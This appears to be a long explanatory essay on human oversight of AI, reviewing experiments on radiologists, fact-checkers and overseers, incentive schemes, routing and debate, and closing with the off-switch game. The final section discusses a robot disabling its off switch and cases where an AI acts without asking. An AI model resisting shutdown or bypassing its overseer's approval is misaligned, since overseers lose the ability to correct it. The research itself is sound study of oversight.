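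Seeing the AI's estimates made no significant difference to the radiologists' accuracy on average, although they paid attention to them. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The patient's history was about as useful with the AI's estimate on the screen as without it, so the advice doesn't seem to have stopped the radiologists from using what they knew.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's estimate made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its estimate was somewhere in the middle.

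Ignorance of the tool is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had studied 50 examples of its output and answered comprehension questions, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. Laziness also seems unlikely, since they took about 4% longer with the AI's help, and offering some of them a chance to win a $120 bonus, with better odds if they were accurate, made no significant difference.

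### Two mistakes in combining evidence

An ideal reasoner can't do worse on average by seeing an extra estimate, since they could always ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes that would produce the pattern they had found. They described each radiologist's final estimate with the equation

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times (\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \times \log(\text{own odds}),$$

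where the evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the number by which its estimate should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. In the version that fitted best, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion, much like the hiring managers and bail judges who overruled their scoring tools too often. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

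An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of all patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and correctly puts the chance at 50%, since half of all patients with such a shadow have the condition. The AI looks at the same shadow and estimates 30%. Suppose that, of every 100 patients with the shadow, the AI gives this estimate to 15 of the 50 who are ill and 30 of the 50 who are healthy, and gives the rest higher estimates. Then 15 of the 45 patients who get the 30% estimate are ill, so the radiologist should lower the estimate from 50% to 33%.

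A radiologist who forgets about the overlap will see that the AI's 30% is higher than the 10% of patients who have the condition overall, and take it as a second sign of illness. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by almost four, which would raise the radiologist's own estimate from 50% to 79%.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's estimate of 30% | Radiologist's new estimate |
|---|---|
| Allows for the overlap and gives it full weight | 33% |
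| Allows for the overlap but gives it a quarter of the proper weight | 46% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives it full weight | 79% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives it a quarter of the proper weight | 58% |

Underweighting the AI wastes information because it moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, while ignoring the overlap can make the estimate move the wrong way. In this example, underweighting the AI limits the damage from ignoring the overlap, so training the radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

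Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in the real readings. In 22.5% of them, the AI's estimate should have moved the radiologist one way, but ignoring the overlap would make it seem to point the other way. Seeing the estimate increased the average error in these cases by 4.2 percentage points. In another 52.4%, ignoring the overlap would exaggerate the evidence without reversing it, and the average error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would do neither, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

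The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and a model can fit people's answers well even if they didn't reason that way. Individual results also varied widely around the averages, and about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but people with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

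Overseers of AI agents could easily make the second mistake. Suppose an agent reads a site's maintenance records, summarises them for the overseer, and says it is 95% confident that its plan is safe. If the overseer is reassured by the summary and then counts the agent's confidence as a further reason to approve, they count the maintenance records twice.

### Assigning the case to one or the other

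If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, a hospital should let the AI decide the easy cases alone, to save money, and show its estimate to a radiologist in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the hospital should do given how radiologists actually behave, assuming that each radiologist reading costs $10 and the AI's estimate is free.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, radiologists did better with its help than without it, but the AI did better still on its own. Its help didn't save the radiologists time, so there was no reason to involve them. When the AI was unsure, the radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its estimate made them do worse. So the best policy usually gave the case either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist.

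The share of cases in which radiologists should take part depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Radiologists who combined evidence perfectly, by contrast, should see the AI's estimate in 79% of cases, even if a miss cost $10,000.

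Confidence-based routing means accepting the AI's judgment when it is confident and sending other cases to people. A later fact-checking experiment also supports this approach, but with less negative results for AI assistance. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and show people the AI's prediction in the rest, although showing it had a negligible benefit. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's.

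One weakness of confidence-based routing as a method of oversight is that it sends people only the cases in which the AI has doubts. If an AI doesn't know that a worker is standing under a load, it may be very confident that lifting the load is safe, and nobody who could see the worker would review the decision. The radiology data contain few such cases, since the X-ray usually gives some hint of the problem. Hiding an agent's opinion from the overseer who approves its actions would also be hard, because the proposed action reveals it.

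CheXpert is also an old kind of system that gives a number for each condition without explaining it. A current model could read the clinical history, which would make some of the radiologists' information redundant. It could also explain that its estimate rests mainly on a particular shadow, which might help radiologists notice when its evidence overlaps with their own. Agarwal and colleagues say that their advice to have people and AI work separately may not hold for generative AI.

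### When the AI is the stronger partner

The radiologists' failure to benefit is fairly typical. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

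The result depended heavily on which of them that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
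| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, which is discouraging for anyone who wants people to oversee systems that outperform them. But a nurse who knows that two patients have swapped beds is in a different position from somebody who can't tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, because the nurse doesn't need to be good at diagnosis to know that the AI has the wrong patient. The meta-analysis didn't separate cases like the nurse's from the rest.

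Newer evidence doesn't support the hope that the shortfall will disappear as AI improves. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI, which has almost no studies in common with their first, found an even larger shortfall. There had been some signs of improvement earlier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

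The two analyses disagree about what might help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and only three experiments had given people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave explanations, and the combination did better relative to the stronger of the two when people and the AI divided the work. These comparisons were exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. Still, dividing the work would avoid having to weigh two opinions against each other, which the radiologists found difficult.

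Recent medical studies of language models show a similar shortfall. In *RareLens* (2026), a model for rare diseases substantially improved doctors' performance, but doctors using it still did worse than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, from 2026, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

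The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, but people can also give such advice too much. *AI Consilium* also describes how systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully prevent this.

### Knowing what the model cannot see

People sometimes beat a stronger model by using information it lacks, as they did with the house photographs in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to remind people what information the model is missing. They asked 664 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the quality of the materials and finish, and the type of heating.

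Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. One group heard nothing about the model's blind spots. A second group got one notice about them before practising, and a third group got the notice and a reminder beside every house.

In all three groups, people's estimates were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. The reminders did not significantly improve accuracy, but they changed how some people used the model. People who had spent a lot of time browsing homes tended to disregard it unless the reminders were constant. One wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because the model was missing information. With constant reminders, they more often combined the model's estimate with the facts it lacked. The single notice made less experienced people less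 accurate, perhaps because they were told to correct the model but given no help judging by how much.

Participants may have had little left to learn from the reminders. With only eight facts to look at and regular feedback, participants in every group worked out that bathrooms and materials mattered. They also learned to ignore the heating. Adding it to the model would have raised the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already provided most of the same information. Few overseers get feedback this quickly or have so few facts to consider.

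In another experiment, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people used their private information badly for a simpler reason. When asked to predict demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time.

The ice-cream kiosk illustrates the problem with this. Suppose the owner's forecasts are always 10 too high. On an ordinary day the program correctly predicts 100 sales, the owner guesses 110, and splitting the difference gives 105. On the day of the school trip, which adds 20 sales, the program still predicts 100, the owner guesses 130, and splitting the difference gives 115 when the true figure is 120. No fixed weight would be right on both days, because the owner's guess deserves no weight on the ordinary day and two-thirds on the day of the trip.

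This habit of averaging increased prediction errors by between 20% and 61%. Telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it used them. In another experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly recommends asking people for an adjustment instead of a forecast. One of Holstein and colleagues' participants did this without being told to. They started from the model's price, assumed that the model had allowed for an average number of bathrooms and average materials, and adjusted the price up or down from there.

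This method is harder to use when a person's knowledge doesn't come as a separate fact. The radiologists knew from the instructions that the AI had only the X-ray. But a radiologist's impression of an X-ray mixes features the AI has detected with features it has missed, and the radiologist can't easily discount the ones it has detected. An overseer who knows about the school trip can use the method much more easily than one who has a bad feeling about a plan.

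### Why it helps if errors don't overlap

Even someone who reasons perfectly may not know how much to trust the AI. Its developers may have replaced it recently, or people may never have used it for this kind of task. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can be certain that using an AI's forecast will give better results on average than ignoring it.

They assume that the person knows how good their own forecasts are and how the AI's forecasts usually compare with them. Both are easier to learn than the AI's accuracy, which the person can learn only by waiting to see what happens. The person looks at how far the AI's forecast is from the one they expected it to make. Suppose the AI usually predicts sales of about 105 when the person predicts 100. If it predicts 120 today, the surprise is 15, and the person might raise their own forecast a little.

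The AI's forecast may be higher than the person expected because sales are heading higher than the person thinks, or because the AI has erred upward. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the person's, an upward error by the AI suggests that the person's forecast is too low. Both explanations are then reasons to raise the forecast, and a small enough increase is sure to reduce the average squared error. If the two tend to make the same errors, an upward error by the AI suggests that the person's forecast is already too high. The explanations then point in opposite directions, so the person can't tell whether to raise or lower the forecast.

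With errors that go in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement is possible only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is the person's forecast, so the fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. $\delta$ is the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. If $\delta$ is 10 and a fifth of the variation is error, $\gamma$ has to be below 2. The limit is lower for more accurate forecasters. With the same $\delta$ and only a twentieth of the variation due to error, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.5.

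Byun and Wilder measured how closely GPT-5's errors matched people's. The correlation was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. They also tried several ways of prompting the models to contribute something different, such as telling them to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

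The 0.96 figure probably exaggerates how alike people and the model are. If both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same large amount, even if they based their forecasts on different evidence. The people in these datasets also worked mostly from public information, as the model did.

An overseer with their own view of the site should share fewer errors with the AI. The guarantee holds even if their errors are unrelated, so they don't have to go in opposite directions. If we swap the roles, an organisation that knows its AI's record but not its overseers' could safely give some weight to an overseer who relies on separate evidence, as long as the overseer's judgments have some relationship to the truth. It would have no such guarantee for an overseer who had only read the AI's own summary. Nobody seems to have measured how closely people's errors correlate with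 those of the AI agents they supervise in their own workplaces.

### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

Overseers also have to keep paying attention, and this gets harder to arrange as AI systems improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, researchers at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a sensible firm to hold back a better AI, to drop human oversight and accept occasional failures, or even to choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

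Suppose a worker reviews an AI's answers and earns a reward $R$ for each final answer that is right. The AI is wrong with probability $p$. A careful check costs the worker effort worth $c$ and always catches a mistake. Checking raises the chance of the reward by $p$, so it is worth the effort only if

$$pR \ge c, \quad \text{or} \quad R \ge \frac{c}{p}.$$

If checking an AI's answer takes $1 worth of effort and the AI is wrong one time in ten, the employer has to pay at least $10 for each right answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, the reward has to be at least $1,000. The employer also has to pay it for almost every answer, since almost every answer is right whether or not anybody checked.

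Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the cost of keeping up a given level of effort still grows without limit as the AI's mistakes become rarer, even if payment depends in complicated ways on which answers were right. Such schemes, which include random spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, may slow the growth.

This result assumes that people care only about money and effort. Nurses and pilots have other reasons to be careful, though Wharton argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails. The result also covers only payments based on whether the final answer was right. An employer who could recognise every time a worker caught a real AI error could pay $1,000 for each one, which would cost only $1 per answer on average. But a worker might go years without earning anything, so few people would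 accept the job.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant mistakes. If the employer secretly puts an error into 5% of the AI's answers and pays $20 for each one the worker corrects, every careful check earns $1 on average, however good the AI is. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or workers will learn to recognise them and stop looking for others, so they suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past.

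It also helps if people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose it is wrong once in 100 answers, but all its mistakes fall in one recognisable tenth of the tasks. It is then wrong one time in ten on those tasks, so a $10 reward is enough to motivate careful checks there, and nobody needs to check the others. Wharton therefore advises firms to prefer an AI with predictable weaknesses to one that is equally reliable at everything.

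The incentive problem is less serious for facts the overseer already knows. A nurse who knows about the swapped beds only has to read the AI's recommendation closely enough to see which patient it names, without investigating anything. A hospital can't plant an error that only the nurse would recognise, because whoever plants it has to know the right answer. But it can plant wrong doses, and a nurse who is watching for those is more likely to notice that the medicine is for the patient who used to be in that bed.

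## Whether human knowledge improves the checking of AI answers

Unlike the nurse who knows about the swapped beds, many overseers know no decisive fact and have to judge answers they couldn't have produced themselves. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested whether questioning the model lets people do this. They used a simplified form of sandwiching, with an existing answer key in place of the experts.

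Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU has exam questions at school, university and professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they depended on the model, which had the full text. Five people worked on each test, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it. They could ask the model anything, and could restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer.

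| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people questioning the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tests, people who asked the model questions scored about 10 points higher than the model, and improved on their own unaided scores by more. Some asked about individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. With the stories, one reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation and then find it in the text.

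These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers excluded one person from each group because those two, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, did not need the model's help. This fits the design, which requires overseers who know less than the model, but it also removes the people least likely to benefit. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers rarely do. This doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question was at maximum confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

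### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants could have achieved their exam results without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 57. They will get about 14 of those right and score 57, which matches the average unaided score. Now suppose they accept the model's answers on those 57 questions instead of guessing. The model got 57% of the exam questions right when Bowman and colleagues asked it directly, without special prompting. At that rate, the participant gets about 33 of the 57 right and scores 76, almost exactly what people scored with the model's help.

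Such a participant contributes knowledge that the model lacks, but never catches a flaw in anything it says. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original data. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Long conversations don't seem to have helped people who didn't know the answer. On the story questions, the average was 4.5 messages for both right and wrong answers. Looking up a quotation in the story is a real check that requires no prior knowledge.

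This evidence is correlational. Hard questions take longer, and people who notice the model contradicting itself may keep asking. Longer conversations could therefore end in more mistakes than short conversations about easy questions, even if the extra messages helped. To test whether they help, researchers would have to randomly assign how many messages each participant could send.

If the explanation is right, the benefit should shrink as models learn more facts, because people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't. An overseer with local knowledge might still gain from the same strategy if the AI can't get that knowledge itself. For example, a site manager could answer the questions about the site and defer to the AI on everything else.

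### Checking answers without knowing the subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that most participants knew very little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which had initially answered three of each person's four correctly. The instructions recommended the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found helpful.

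Participants got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have got 75% by accepting the model's initial answers. They reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, but their overall score implies that they also rejected about 100 initial answers that were right.

The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 40 of them, participants had exposed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had simply given the correct answer this time. So some people caught errors in subjects they didn't know, but looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives people competently.

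Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before they began. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, though they did better than the other half on questions where the model was initially wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 similar questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%.

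On average, doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what we already believe. Someone who confirms two or three of the many claims in a long answer may conclude that the whole answer is right. In the group of ten people who did not see AI answers, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to tell whether seeing the AI's answer would have lowered the best scores.

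These were old models, and experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to help. The experiments also provide little evidence about overseers who know relevant facts of their own, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects in which participants wouldn't know any.

Debate may help human judges more than a single adviser does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, so it doesn't credit the debate with answers they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which means they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Weaker AI models did not improve through debate as people did, so they may be poor stand-ins for human judges.

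### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Participants in these experiments had to decide for themselves when to trust the AI, a choice that confidence-based routing makes for them. Jain and colleagues tested this method at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

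The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 out of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, its confidence was 61%.

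The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers recruited 475 people online, who did their own research. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, still well below the AI.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences adds about 30 correct answers, or 1.6% of the total, and brings overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, but a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

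Routing helped because people and the AI made different mistakes. This doesn't show that people had private information. The participants had no special connection to the sentences, and they searched the same public web as the AI. They may have had better access, since they could open whole pages while the AI's search tool returned only short extracts. If that was their advantage, they would lose it if the AI could open pages too.

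### Showing people evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also looked for the best way to help people with the low-confidence sentences. They divided participants into ten groups, one with no help and nine that saw different parts of the AI's work. Three of the groups show the main result:

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
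|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Its search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(These figures are for individuals, so they are lower than the majority votes. The 45% is an estimate that follows from the other two figures in its row.)

People who saw everything did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Only the group that saw the search results and quotations did significantly better overall than people without help. Showing people the AI's verdicts is especially risky with routing, because routing sends them the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. The AI's verdicts were wrong on four in ten of these 280 sentences.

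Suppose the AI, checking a sentence about a town's population in 2020, finds a page with the figure for 2010, overlooks the date, and calls the sentence accurate. Someone who sees only the quotation has to decide what it proves and may notice the date, while someone who also sees the AI's neat explanation and verdict can easily accept them without checking. The quotation is useful to both people, even though the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

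When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict alone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell when the verdict came with the AI's reasoning or confidence score, even though the screen warned that the AI could be mistaken. Offering a bonus for accurate work didn't solve the problem. One group saw arguments for opposite verdicts and did about as well as people without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which were very long.

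The researchers then repeated the quotation design with enough people for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of routing to 91.3%, from 89.3% in the first round. The quotations probably account for only part of this gain, because the new experiment was open to people who had taken part before.

A later round supports this suspicion. Unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing with their majority vote reached 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with the quotations, so the quotations no longer made a real difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%. As people got better at finding evidence themselves, they had less to gain from the AI's help and could still be misled by its conclusions. An organisation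 that tests a checking tool on new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have experience.

### Routing on other tasks

The AI's confidence was a less useful guide in later tests by Xu and colleagues, who tried the method on tasks including science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time by itself, and routing raised this to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

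*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers, several of whom work at Sampura, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A router that always picked the right answer when either the people or Sonnet had it would have been right 78.0% of the time.

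The researchers tested routers on 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of help and measure of confidence. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of whichever source was more accurate alone.

The 78.0% is probably out of reach because it includes people's lucky guesses. If a question has two options, someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time when the AI is wrong, and no router could predict which half. The researchers also picked tasks on which AI models did fairly badly, which left people more mistakes to correct. More promisingly, people's errors were less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than two different models' errors were with each other (0.60). This is a reason for an organisation that wants a second opinion on an AI's answer to ask a person before asking another AI.

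Help from the AI seemed to reduce the benefit of this difference. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, but on the questions Sonnet had got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. An organisation that judged the tool only by overall accuracy would have missed these declines. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, but the pattern resembles what happened when Google DeepMind's participants saw the AI's verdicts.

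### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All of these methods ask each person for a complete answer. On a difficult question that spans several fields, there may be nobody who can give one. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgments like this.

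Their method works for questions with a fixed list of options, each with its own specialist. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the option in that person's field is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer, but if not, they have only ruled out one option.

Let $K$ be the number of options and $A$ the AI's accuracy, which nobody knows yet. Look only at the questions where a specialist ruled something out, and let $q$ be the share in which the AI had picked the excluded option. If the specialists are reliable, the AI never picks the excluded option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to exclude any of them. The chance that the two coincide is therefore $1/(K-1)$, so

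$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad A = 1 - (K-1)q.$$

Suppose there are four options, and specialists rule one out on each of 200 questions. If the AI picked the excluded option on 10 of them, $q$ is 0.05 and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. It probably got about 30 questions wrong. The specialists have identified 10 of these, but nobody knows which the other 20 or so are.

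An exclusion tells us less than a right answer does, so the estimate is less precise. One more match between the AI's choice and an exclusion would lower the estimate by 1.5 points. To be as precise as $n$ right answers, we need

$$\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n$$

exclusions. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many, so the method works best when there are few options and the AI is usually right.

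The experiments support this, although no specialists took part. The researchers generated the exclusions from answer keys, as if every specialist were perfectly reliable. On medical exam questions, they used 300 exclusions to estimate GPT-5-nano's accuracy at 92.7%, averaged over three runs, which matched the result from the full answer key. On a much harder task, sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, exclusions alone gave an estimate of 11% on a small set of reports, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Right answers gave an estimate of 19%. Combining a few right answers with many exclusions usually gave steadier estimates than either did alone.

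Yin and colleagues also used the exclusions to improve AI systems. They had software search for better ways to organise a group of AI agents, scoring each design by how well it avoided the excluded options. The resulting systems did better on three benchmarks than designs people wrote by hand.

The formula can go badly wrong if specialists don't exclude the wrong options evenly. Suppose the AI's true accuracy is 70% on questions with four options. The estimate depends on how often the specialist happens to exclude the option the AI wrongly picked:

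| Chance that the specialist excludes the AI's wrong answer | Share of questions on which the AI picked the excluded option ($q$) | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% | 91% |
| 1 in 3 (even exclusions) | 10% | 70% |
| 1 in 2 | 15% | 55% |

We should expect the result in the first row if people choose which options to rule out. They will tend to exclude absurd options that the AI wouldn't have picked anyway, so the AI will look better than it is. Assigning specialists at random prevents this only if they all answer. If cardiologists decline to judge the confusing cases of chest pain, and those are the cases in which the AI wrongly suspects heart disease, the AI will again look better than it is.

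Mistaken exclusions usually make the AI look worse. In the earlier example, if 2% of the exclusions rule out the right answer, the estimate falls from 85% to about 80%. Statisticians have developed versions of the method for uneven or unreliable exclusions, but Yin and colleagues have not yet incorporated them. Questions without a fixed list of options also pose a problem.

A capable AI could also acquire most of what specialists know about their own fields. But the method would work equally well with local knowledge. Yin and colleagues give the example of a fault in a large online service, where the engineers responsible for each part can say whether their part caused the problem. One team might know that its part was switched off at the time, even if nobody recorded this. The team could then rule out its part without understanding the rest of the service or the AI's explanation of the fault.

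## When an AI should defer to a person who knows less overall

The engineers who know that their part of a service was off can tell the AI. Letting a person make the whole decision is a bigger step than accepting information from them. An AI does this when it asks before acting and abides by the answer, or when it lets somebody switch it off. It isn't obvious why an AI should do this if it knows far more than the person.

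### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a goal that removes this reason. The paper's robot aims to do whatever is best for a particular person, but is unsure what that is. It can immediately take the action it has in mind, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

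In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, while not booking is worth zero. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. So asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

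The same reasoning works for any action. Let $U$ be its value to the person, which the robot doesn't know. If the person always answers correctly, the advantage of asking is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

If the person allows only good actions, the average result is never worse than the best the robot can do by deciding alone, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Rob, the robot, may know far more than Alice about hotels and prices, but she can still improve the decision because she knows whether she wants to go.

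This result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim at the person's good, and the person must know how good the action would be for them and answer accordingly. Asking must have no drawbacks, and the robot must have no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, study that source, and then decide for itself.

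### When the person can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an example in which deferring would be a mistake. When a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to recognise a real problem.

Neth calculates how little error it takes to make asking a mistake when the AI is already confident. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so there is a 90% chance that she wants it. Her answer may mislead Rob, for instance because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The same calculation for the original example gives a much higher limit:

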